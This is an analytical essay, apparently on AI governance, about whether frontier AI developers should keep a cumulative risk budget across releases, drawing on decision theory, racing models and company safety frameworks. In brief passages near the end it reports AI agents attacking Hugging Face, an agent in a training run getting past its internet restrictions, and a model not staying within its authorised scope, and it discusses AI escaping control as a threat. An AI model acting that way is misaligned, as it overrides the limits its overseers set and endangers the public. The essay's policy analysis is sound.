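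Past risk would matter if the harm of exposure grew faster than the exposure. Suppose the harm to the public, in units of future value, equals the square of its total exposure in percentage points, divided by 100. The first release does 0.04 units of harm. The sixth raises total exposure from 9.6 to 11.4 points and does 0.38 units, more than nine times as much. The gain needed to justify a release rises from 2.08 for the first to 2.43 for the sixth. Someone who believes there is a limit to how much risk one person may be asked to bear over a lifetime would accept a harm function like this.

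However, neither account of the wrong of risk implies that belief by itself. On Oberdiek's view, an exposure takes away safe options only while it lasts, so a model that can do no more harm no longer takes any away. On Finkelstein's view, past harms can remain harms, but it doesn't follow that each is worse than the last. The ledger therefore needs the accelerating scale as a further premise.

Past exposure might instead create an obligation. If the five releases wronged people, the developer may owe them compensation or an apology, and others may be entitled to blame it. But it owes this even if it never releases another model, and meeting the obligation doesn't make the sixth model any safer. A regulator might still refuse permission until the developer has met it, much as a court might refuse to renew the licence of someone with unpaid fines. After that, the objection would no longer apply,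 although a cumulative ledger would still include the same 9.6%.

Consent makes a stronger link between the past and the next release. Suppose the public agreed to bear a total risk of 10% from the series, including risk already survived. The sixth release would then expose people to more risk than they accepted, even if it were no more dangerous than the first. This follows from their agreement and requires no theory of harm. If they had instead agreed to 2% for each release, their consent would cover the sixth.

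### What a regulator could take from this

A regulator acts for people whose attitudes to risk differ, and many of those attitudes are rational on Buchak's theory. For the same 2% release, judged from the start, the four weightings in the table require gains from 2.04 to 21.1. Only the last weighting raises the required gain because of the earlier releases. A regulator that applied it to everyone would impose one permissible attitude on people who hold others, and would need a justification beyond its permissibility. Machina's theory doesn't provide one, since it starts from an agent's existing preferences.

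The regulator also can't assume that a developer's preferences match the public's. A resolute developer keeps to the plan it judged best, but if it counted only part of the public's loss when it made the plan, it is keeping to a bad decision. Following the plan has value for the public only if the plan was good for them or they relied on it.

The other arguments need fewer contested premises, but they support keeping records other than a single total. To share risk fairly, a regulator needs to know which groups each release exposed and which groups benefited. To enforce compensation, it needs to know which exposures a developer has already paid for. If it accepts that exposure is a harm, it can add a charge to every new release without looking at the old ones. Subtracting survived risk from the remaining risk budget is appropriate if the people at risk consented to a total on those terms,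 or if the harm of exposure grows faster as exposure accumulates.

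## How could a ledger work as a commitment device?

A developer can have a reason to keep a ledger even if it accepts that survived risk is sunk and has no unusual attitude to risk. It may expect to judge badly when the sixth release is ready. Setting a limit in advance and recording how much of it has been used could stop the developer from making a release that it would have rejected if it were thinking clearly.

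### Plans that fall apart

Some plans are best when people make them, but people abandon them when they decide again later. Economists call this time inconsistency, and Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) made it a central problem in economic policy. According to the background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004), the article is about policies that governments choose in sequence, such as tax rates.

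Suppose a government wants companies to build factories, so it promises to tax them lightly. Once the factories are built, a heavy tax would raise money without undoing the investment, and a government that reconsiders the tax each year will break its promise. Companies that foresee this won't build. The government ends up worse off than if it had been unable to raise the tax, even though its goals never changed.

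In a later paper, Kydland and Prescott explain that the conflict can arise without any uncertainty. A planner who solves the problem again after the first period, "taking as given decisions already made", finds a plan that differs from the original. They conclude that discretionary policy relies on the principle of choosing the best action in the current situation, and that this principle is invalid. The argument that survived risk is sunk relies on the same principle.

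The principle holds for an expected utility maximiser that faces only chance, because its later choices match its original plan. It can fail when other people act on what they expect the planner to do. A rival might agree to slow down because the developer has promised to keep its total risk below 10%. Once the rival has slowed down, a sixth release would win more customers, and a developer that decides afresh may go ahead with it. A rival that expects this has no reason to slow down.

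A plan can also fail because the planner's preferences change as the moment of choice approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worker who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever a contribution falls due, prefers one more small indulgence. A developer might face a similar reversal when a model is finished and a rival is about to launch.

### Twenty releases

Suppose the future is worth 100 and each release carries a 2% risk, so a release needs a gain of at least 2.04 to be worth the risk. The developer has twenty models on the way, and each adds 1.5 by the standard the developer accepts in advance. At each decision, the managers also count the customers they might lose to a rival, so the gain looks like 2.5. For simplicity, assume people have fully enjoyed each model's gain by the time the next is ready, so the future is worth 100 again before every decision.

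Given its true gain, a release is worth 0.98 × 101.5, or 99.47, which is 0.53 less than holding back. Under pressure, it seems to be worth 0.98 × 102.5, or 100.45, which is 0.45 more than holding back. A developer that judges each release separately therefore approves all twenty, at a cumulative risk of 33.2%. The last release looks as good as the first, so judging case by case never gives the developer a reason to stop.

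A developer with a 10% risk budget makes the same mistake about every release, but its ledger stops it after five releases, when cumulative risk is 9.6%. The table compares the expected value of three approaches, calculated before the first release. The calculation counts gains that people have already enjoyed, even if a catastrophe comes later.

| Approach | All twenty releases truly add 1.5 | The sixth truly adds 6 instead |
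|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgment | 100.0 | 103.9 |
| Ledger with a 10% budget | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Case by case, under pressure | 91.2 | 95.2 |

The ledger saves 6.3 units in the first column, but it performs worse than perfect judgment because it lets five bad releases through. A running total doesn't distinguish good releases from bad ones, so the ledger allows bad releases while there is room in the budget and blocks good ones afterwards. If the sixth release truly adds 6, making it after five safe releases would be worth 103.9, so a developer that follows the ledger loses 3.9 by holding it back.

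Even then, the ledger does better overall than judging case by case, because it also blocks fourteen bad releases. If one of those fourteen had a true gain of 6 instead, the result would reverse. The argument for a ledger thus depends on how often pressure misleads the developer. How far AI developers' standards drift is an empirical question.

### Commitment against flexibility

The economists Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied a similar trade-off for savers in 2006. In their theory, a saver expects to be tempted to overspend, which is a reason to restrict future choices. But the saver also expects to learn more later, such as how much they need the money in a particular year, which is a reason to keep choices open. The economists found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and they worked out when that minimum is the only restriction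 the saver needs.

Under a minimum-saving rule, the saver can respond to changing needs as long as they save at least the minimum. They can't save less by claiming a greater need, because the rule has no way of separating real needs from temptations. A risk budget works in much the same way. The developer chooses freely among releases that fit within the budget, but once the budget is used up, a claim that the next model is especially valuable doesn't justify an exception. A limit this crude makes sense only if nobody can reliably check such claims. If the managers knew that pressure always added exactly 1 to their estimates, they could subtract 1 and would need no ledger.

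One weakness of the comparison is that a limit on total spending protects money, which runs out when spent, while survived risk uses up nothing. The theory of saving supports a limit that people can't override when tempted, but it doesn't explain why that limit should be on a running total.

Before it adopts a limit, the developer needs to estimate what share of its later releases will be valuable. Suppose that some of them truly add 6 and the rest add 1.5, and that the managers would approve all of them. Approving everything is better than blocking everything if more than 12% of the releases are valuable, since each of those gains 3.88 and each of the others loses 0.53. A developer that expects one release in five to be that valuable should not commit to this ledger, even if it knows that its judgment is poor.

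Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates what is lost by committing early in a different AI setting, where a regulator sets the shares of a company's computing power that go to capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested, fixing constant shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be loses little, unless safety work also makes AI more capable. The result is encouraging for simple rules, but it comes from a scenario built on judgments about risk. It also concerns how to divide computing power, and the value of a release might vary much more.

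### Why a running total can bind

If the developer only intends to be careful, no single release clearly breaks that intention, because each of the twenty carries only a 2% risk and seems worth it. A running total marks a definite point at which another release would break the rule.

Quinn's self-torturer, who turns up an electric current for money, has the same difficulty, but at high settings he at least feels the pain. A developer that has survived a 33% risk feels the same as one that has taken no risk, so only a record can show the difference.

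Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer needs a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Michael Bratman's view that a rational person adopts a plan and sticks to it when repeatedly revising it would lead to a situation they would regret. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that the self-torturer only has to stop in good time, by sometimes declining what would be best at that moment. He can do this without choosing the stopping point in advance.

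Bratman's argument is harder to apply to releases. The self-torturer who goes too far is certain to regret it, but two thirds of developers that make all twenty releases will avoid catastrophe and get every gain they hoped for. They may be satisfied with their choice, and if the catastrophe is extinction, the other third won't survive to regret theirs. The case for stopping therefore has to rest on what the developer can expect beforehand.

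The psychiatrist George Ainslie's explanation of willpower does fit this case. He argues that people resist temptation by treating the present choice as a precedent for similar future choices, and that a personal rule groups those choices together. In the example, the sixth release seems to bring a benefit of 0.45. But the managers can predict that the seventh decision will look just like the sixth when they reach it. Judged in advance, the seventh release would lose 0.53, or 0.52 after allowing for the chance of not surviving the sixth. If approving one means approving both, the pair loses 0.07, so considering just two decisions together is enough to change the answer.

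The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed a related theory in 2004. People don't remember exactly how strong a past temptation was, so they judge their own willpower by what they did. After a lapse, they are less confident that they will resist next time, so they have less reason to resist now. A company may be even more prone to this than a person because its staff change. New managers can see that the company exceeded its budget, but may not know how good the reason was.

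The precedent an exception sets could justify refusing even a good release. Suppose the sixth release truly adds 6 and fourteen later releases would each add 1.5. If making an exception for the sixth caused the rule to collapse, the developer would make all the others too, and the exception would be worth 97.5, compared with 100 for holding back. The exception is worthwhile only if the chance that it destroys the rule is below about 61%. Rule-makers can also be too strict, since in Bénabou and Tirole's theory people who fear precedents too much can become excessively rigid.

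The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar idea in 1993 to defend honouring sunk costs. Someone who wants to see more plays, but knows they will often feel like staying at home, can buy tickets in advance. On the night, the money is gone whether or not they go, so a purely forward-looking person might stay in. A person who hates wasting money will go, and if they know this about themselves, they can use the sunk cost to carry out their plan.

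A ledger gives survived risk a similar role, except that the purpose is to hold something back. Nozick also thought that an action can take on the value of what it symbolises. The sixth release might stand for all the releases that would follow, just as the self-torturer might see the next setting as a step towards the last one. But both mechanisms rely on a feeling, either dislike of waste or dread of what an act represents. A company can't count on its managers to feel that way about a risk that did no harm, so it has to create the reluctance through its rules and the people who enforce them.

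### What the entries are for

On this account, past entries matter because a rule uses them, not because they are costs. The 9.6% risk from the first five releases did no damage, and making the sixth release wouldn't waste it. The entries are useful because no present choice can alter them, which is also why a perfect planner would ignore them. Pressure from a rival's launch next week could distort the estimated gain from the sixth release, but it can't change the recorded risk figures for the first five.

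If auditors find that the risk figure for a withdrawn model was an honest underestimate, correcting it wouldn't make the rule better at resisting pressure, so the commitment-device argument gives no reason to take away the remaining allowance. But if the developer deliberately understated the figure, the auditors would have a reason to correct it, because a developer that can get away with false entries isn't bound by the ledger.

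If the developer's only rival left the market and the pressure disappeared, the developer could judge each release properly, and the 9.6% would no longer count. Someone who believed that survived risk was really spent would still count it.

A limit of five releases would have stopped the developer at the same point as the 10% budget. But a risk budget rewards safer models, because a developer that cut the risk of each release to 1% could make ten releases within the same budget.

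### Do people keep to their own limits?

Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, compared the risks people planned to take with the risks they actually took. They first studied 187,521 traders at an online brokerage between June 2013 and August 2015. For every position, the brokerage made traders set a loss limit and a gain limit at which it would close the position automatically. Traders could move the limits later or close the position themselves.

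The largest group of traders, 46%, usually set the loss limit closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, so they planned to quit after a smaller loss than gain. When they lost money, they most often moved the loss limit further away. Adjusted for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit, but by the time traders closed their positions, the median loss limit was 5.46 points larger than the gain limit.

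The researchers then ran an experiment with 295 people recruited online, who could bet 50 cents on a fair gamble that doubled or lost the money. One group could bet once. Another could bet up to 26 times, deciding after each result whether to continue. A third could also bet up to 26 times, but chose binding limits beforehand.

Among the people in the third group who decided to bet, 84% planned to stop sooner after losses than after gains, with an average loss limit of $4.20 and an average gain limit of $7.99. But people who decided as they went along were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. The chance to set binding limits raised the share who started betting by 13 percentage points, which suggests that some people anticipated this problem.

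A follow-up with 149 people tested limits that some participants were free to override. Of those who could override their limits and reached one, 80.7% went on to take more risk. Yet people were about as willing to start betting with these soft limits as with binding ones. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". A developer that keeps its own ledger and can amend its budget might be under the same illusion. The budget could even do harm if it led the developer to start a series of releases it would have avoided had it known the limit wouldn't hold.

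After gains, participants in the study stopped earlier than they had intended. Five safe releases are more like a run of wins than a run of losses, so the study doesn't show that surviving a risk leads people to take more risk than they planned. Small bets and individual trades also differ greatly from a company's decisions, which involve boards, lawyers and reputations. The clearest lesson for a ledger is that people often ignore limits they set for themselves if nothing enforces them.

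### Can the budget be re-justified too?

One objection is that a developer that can justify the sixth release can also justify a larger budget. After five releases, it could raise its limit from 10% to 12%, just enough to include the sixth. It could again reason that the early risk is past and that the new release's benefits seem to outweigh its risk. If managers raised the limit each time, they would reach the twentieth release and a cumulative risk of 33.2% without the ledger preventing any release, even if its entries were accurate.

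Defenders of the ledger can answer that raising a budget is a different decision from approving a release. The managers have to say that they now accept a 12% total risk, which may be harder than saying that one model is worth a 2% risk. In another experiment by Heimer and colleagues, 160 people learned the result of their first bet and then had to state the most they were willing to lose and gain in total. They had the same options as in the ordinary game, but their answers resembled the plans people make in advance, with gain limits nearly three times their loss limits. Thinking about the total seems to have brought back the judgment people show when planning, at least for small bets.

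A limit can also work without being unbreakable, as long as the penalty for breaking it is larger than the apparent net benefit of the releases it is meant to deter. If pressure adds 1 to every estimate in the example, a release that truly adds 1.5 seems to bring a net benefit of only 0.45, while one that truly adds 6 looks like 7 and seems to bring 4.86. A penalty of 2 for exceeding the budget would therefore deter the ordinary releases and still allow the valuable one. This depends on the pressure being modest. If a release that truly adds 1.5 looked like 5, its apparent net benefit would be 2.9, and the developer would accept the penalty and go ahead.

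Delay can provide some of this protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a workplace scheme that pays part of a worker's wages into a pension and requires a month's notice to leave. A developer could likewise rule that no increase in its budget takes effect for six months. Managers deciding that far ahead might see the gain as 1.5 and refuse the increase. But a release truly worth 6 would also have to wait.

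The developer could also require the consent of an outsider who doesn't share the pressure. The outsider wouldn't need a ledger if they could judge the true gain from each release, because they would approve the one worth 6 and refuse the others. If they could only add up risks, they would need the ledger but couldn't tell when an exception was justified. A ledger is most useful when outsiders can check a developer's risk estimates much better than its claims about benefits.

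The developer can also get around the limit by changing those estimates. After five releases, it has 0.43% of risk left in its budget. If it can't raise the budget, it can say that the sixth release carries a risk of 0.4% and go ahead. The ledger therefore doesn't bind a developer that controls both the estimates and the limit.

### Who should hold the ledger?

An outside record-keeper can stop a developer from rewriting its own limits, but the developer may still face a rival that is about to launch. Two recent economic models address when competing companies can restrain themselves. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing their technology until they stop for good. Development creates a hazard of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, and the hazard depends only on the more advanced company. A company that stops can keep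 earning from what it has built.

If each company sees at once when the other stops, competition can push the technology only so far. The limit is the point where developing a little further, while the rival stands still, would raise a company's profits by a proportion no larger than the hazard it adds. A company can safely stop there because its rival will see it stop and do the same. The limit depends on the present hazard, not on risk the companies have already survived. In this model, the companies hold back because they can watch each other, without a ledger.

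The commitment can break down if the companies learn of each other's decisions too slowly. Fudenberg and Koh find that, with a long enough delay, racing forever can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing course alone, and disaster is then certain. They also consider companies that aren't sure whether their rival is rational or would never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

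Their second model allows companies to speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the state of safety research improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading company's technology gets ahead of it. The companies can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing no faster than safety. What happens depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous racing would be:

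- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing isn't.

In these formulas, g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' maximum speed. A company's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology advances and falls at a rate β as its rival's does. One of the paper's examples uses g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, and either outcome is possible.

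With those numbers and the paper's discount rate, pacing together from an equal start is worth 0.40 to each company per unit of its initial profit, while racing together is worth 0.345, so both would prefer to pace together. But if a company with a small lead slows down while its rival always races, it gets only 0.340, so it races too. A ledger that only one company follows may require that company to make the same unrewarded sacrifice.

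The two companies can sustain pacing if each will respond when the other departs from it. In one version of the model, both pace as long as the record shows that both always have, and race forever after any departure. A past departure then affects what happens next even if it did no damage, because it triggers a response. A ledger could supply this record, which is another way past entries can matter as parts of a rule. Carrying out the threat would be dangerous, though, because the punishment for breaking the agreement is a race.

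The record also has to be prompt. Companies often use new models internally before anyone outside knows about them, and Fudenberg and Koh find that this lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a lead in secret. If the hazard of getting ahead of safety is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, their formula implies that pacing survives only if a rival finds out before the secret lead can raise the company's profit by more than about 84%. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), could shorten the lag.

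These results support a ledger that is kept by an outsider, covers internal use as well as public launches, and is visible to rivals. The support is indirect, because neither model includes a ledger or a risk budget, and each has only two companies, both concerned solely with profit. The models also suggest that a voluntary ledger would matter most at intermediate hazards, because companies would abandon it at low hazards and would have reason to slow down without it at high ones.

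A shared ledger would also have to track the companies' combined risk. If three companies each used up a 10% budget and their risks were independent, the public would face a cumulative risk of 27%, even though no company had broken its own limit.

A visible record can at first make companies less willing to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, when trust is at an intermediate level, faster detection can initially remove the equilibrium in which both companies stop early, because each does better by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes fast enough.

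## Are frontier AI releases in fact justified from scratch each time?

The commitment argument assumes that developers judge each release separately and give in to pressure. In the twenty-release example, the ledger did better than case-by-case judgment because the managers approved every bad release. If they had caught three bad releases in four, case-by-case judgment would have been worth 97.5, the same as the ledger. The argument therefore depends on what developers compare a new model with and how often they reject a release.

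### What the frameworks measure

Most leading AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company assesses its models together. Every three to six months, it publishes a risk report on all its publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. The company analyses the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, and it must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

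This approach counts some of the risk remaining from earlier releases. Each new report includes the models Anthropic still serves and leaves out those it has withdrawn. Leaving out a withdrawn model is right if it no longer poses a risk, but wrong if, for example, someone stole its weights first. The reports don't include risk that has passed, and there is no risk budget for it to reduce. Anthropic reviews its past decisions to use new models internally, but only to check whether they still look reasonable.

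Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A system card, the document a company publishes alongside a new model, can count as one of those earlier analyses, so each card can raise the baseline for the next model. A series of small improvements could therefore avoid triggering the requirement, though it would eventually do so if the baseline stayed fixed.

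Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assesses individual models and systems against capability thresholds called High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, the High threshold compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, but the required safeguards can change. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) quotes a clause that lets OpenAI lower them if another developer releases an equally capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

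Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind also assesses individual models. It may recommend less security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to assessing each of their most powerful models before putting it on the market. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code seems to let companies judge security risks against openly published models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for safety risks.

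| Framework | Unit assessed | Baseline | Is earlier risk carried forward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All deployed models and some internal ones, every 3–6 months | Absolute risk, with competitors' models as a possible further argument | Only from models still in use |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Each model or system | Tools from 2021 for biological and chemical weapons; competitors' safeguards may lower its own | No |
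| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Each model | Public models may lower the recommended security | No |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Each model, with later updates | Open models for security; unclear for safety | No |

None of the four has a risk budget, so none could carry risk forward in the ledger's sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The study scores written commitments, so a company could be more careful in practice than its score suggests, but it still can't say how much of its risk budget is left if it hasn't stated a total.

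### A baseline that moves

Companies often prefer to estimate marginal risk because absolute risk is hard to measure. Catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about their causes, but companies can test whether people get further on a dangerous task with a new model than without it. The result depends on what other tools people are assumed to have. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a short paper from a 2025 machine learning conference, separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of safety policies found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

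Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe was 0.1% with 2023 technology, and a developer releases one model a year, each adding 0.3 percentage points to the annual risk. Its rule is to release only models that add no more than 0.5 points.

| Year | Added to existing models | Added to 2023 technology | Risk in that year | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.4% | 0.4% |
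| 2 | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.3 points | 1.5 points | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 3.1% | 16.2% |

All ten releases pass when measured against existing models, but the second fails when measured against 2023, so the developer would have to improve its safeguards before going further.

A developer that judged each release from scratch would compare the tenth model with a world that had no such models. This approach instead compares it with a world where nine are already in use, so the model seems to add very little, and the earlier releases make the later ones easier to approve. Adding only 0.3 points may be a good reason to approve one release, but the same was true of the other nine, and here the developer built the whole baseline itself.

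A fixed baseline would stop the annual risk from climbing, but it wouldn't act as a ledger of past risk. Like any reset rule, it would let cumulative risk keep growing. At 0.4% a year, cumulative risk would reach 18.2% after fifty years.

### Would one company's caution lower the total?

Companies have a serious defence for comparing themselves with competitors. Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. It says that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others pressed on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

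Whether one company's stricter measures would lower the total risk depends on the kind of risk. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, each carrying a 1% risk of catastrophe with strong safeguards and 2% with weak ones. If the danger is a single terrorist who will use the least protected model, the total stays at 2% until all three companies have strong safeguards. If the danger is that a model escapes human control, and the companies' risks are independent, stronger safeguards at any one company lower the total.

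| Companies with weak safeguards | Terrorist picks the weakest model | Any model may escape control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| One | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Two | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Three | 2.0% | 5.9% |

The defence holds in the terrorist's case, because once one company has weakened its safeguards, the others add no risk by following, and none of them can bring the risk back down alone. It fails for loss of control, because each company that weakens its safeguards adds about another percentage point of risk.

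Even for misuse, the defence needs conditions that Williams and colleagues doubt. The terrorist has to know which model is the least protected and be able to switch to it easily. Two weakly protected models must also be no more useful together than one, which Williams and colleagues think unlikely because models can have complementary strengths. The company also has to judge a rival's model correctly from the outside. That may be difficult, since Anthropic was still working out whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold when it released the model in May 2025.

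Williams and colleagues call one likely result a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company reasonably judges its own contribution to be small while the total rises unnoticed. They compare it with a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, and require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. A competitor's good safety record therefore raises the standard in transport, while the AI companies' clauses can let a competitor's poor record lower it.

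The defence also applies only to stopping alone, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. It does not justify failing to keep a public record of estimated risk, because keeping one would not slow a company down. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this by committing the company to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect its public mission, must both approve the risk report.

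### How the standards have changed

A developer can also change its standards so that it still complies with them. Anthropic is the easiest company to check, because it keeps a public log of changes to its policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, and that without such logs outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them.

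The clause about competitors broadened over several versions. According to Williams and colleagues, the original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. By October 2024, the policy required only that another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world.

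The October 2024 revision also followed some missed requirements. Anthropic (2026) records that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing made the tests worse. Some tests had also failed to show the safety margin that the old policy required, and Anthropic replaced that requirement with rougher predictions because the science couldn't yet support a precise figure. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

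In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state, from the threats its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later it put that level into effect for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that it was mainly concerned about large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which doesn't require an insider. The explanation may be correct, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the threat analysis or the approaching launch prompted the change.

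The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the capability thresholds or already had the required safeguards. The rewrite separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving highly capable models. One is when Anthropic has a significant lead, and the promise lapses if it loses that lead. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic must match them. An April 2026 revision clarified that the company may still pause in other circumstances.

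thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed this change among his charges against the company, describing it as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic. Its reviewers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep a commitment it won't follow, although they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. The rewrite made Anthropic's assessments broader, since it introduced the regular reports on all deployed models, while weakening what the company must do if the assessment is bad.

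Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that automate AI research has also changed. It counts as crossed if progress runs at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the work. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a large contribution from AI wouldn't cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, because the trend might then continue. This is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a large and growing dependence on AI to do research could go uncounted for as long as something else was slowing progress.

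The change soon mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that in November the nonprofit METR found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely because of AI. The baseline is the previous year's pace, not the pace before AI helped, so the finding doesn't by itself show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article, relays a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. Even if Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it would have to delay only in the two situations above.

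Other changes have tightened safety practices. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards in October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. Anthropic has also given its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

### Models held back

Developers don't always give in to pressure, and in 2026 they voluntarily paused work several times. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run and, the Press Trust of India reported, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters,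 citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic went further in one respect, by delaying a model without an incident to prompt it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security or safety incident led to the decision, and called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes the measure more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

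La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic has begun testing a rule that makes a new model wait 14 days before it can help with research on its successor's capabilities. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

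These decisions are evidence against the assumption that managers approve everything, but they don't show how often managers get it right. Outsiders don't know how many releases the companies should have held back, so they can't tell whether managers catch three bad ones in four. Managers are also under strong pressure to release. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported in June that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within a fortnight. Anthropic ended its first day of trading in November worth $1.75 trillion, and it now has shareholders who want profits.

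No company gave accumulated risk as a reason for stopping. OpenAI was responding to what its current models had done, and Anthropic was trying to make its next model safer. A forward-looking developer would do the same. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers' choices change the size of the risk, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. That is a good reason to delay if the delay is likely to reduce the risk, but it doesn't establish how much total risk would be too much.

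### Challenger and Columbia

NASA is the best-known example of an organisation relaxing its standards after repeated success. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint sealed by rubber O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals, but engineers had found such damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA kept flying.

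The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer had accepted growing risk. In 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of the seals, then waived the restriction for every flight up to the accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, said that officials lowered their standards a little each time "because we got away with it last time". He also objected that they treated a seal eroded by a third as having a safety factor of three, although the design called for no erosion.

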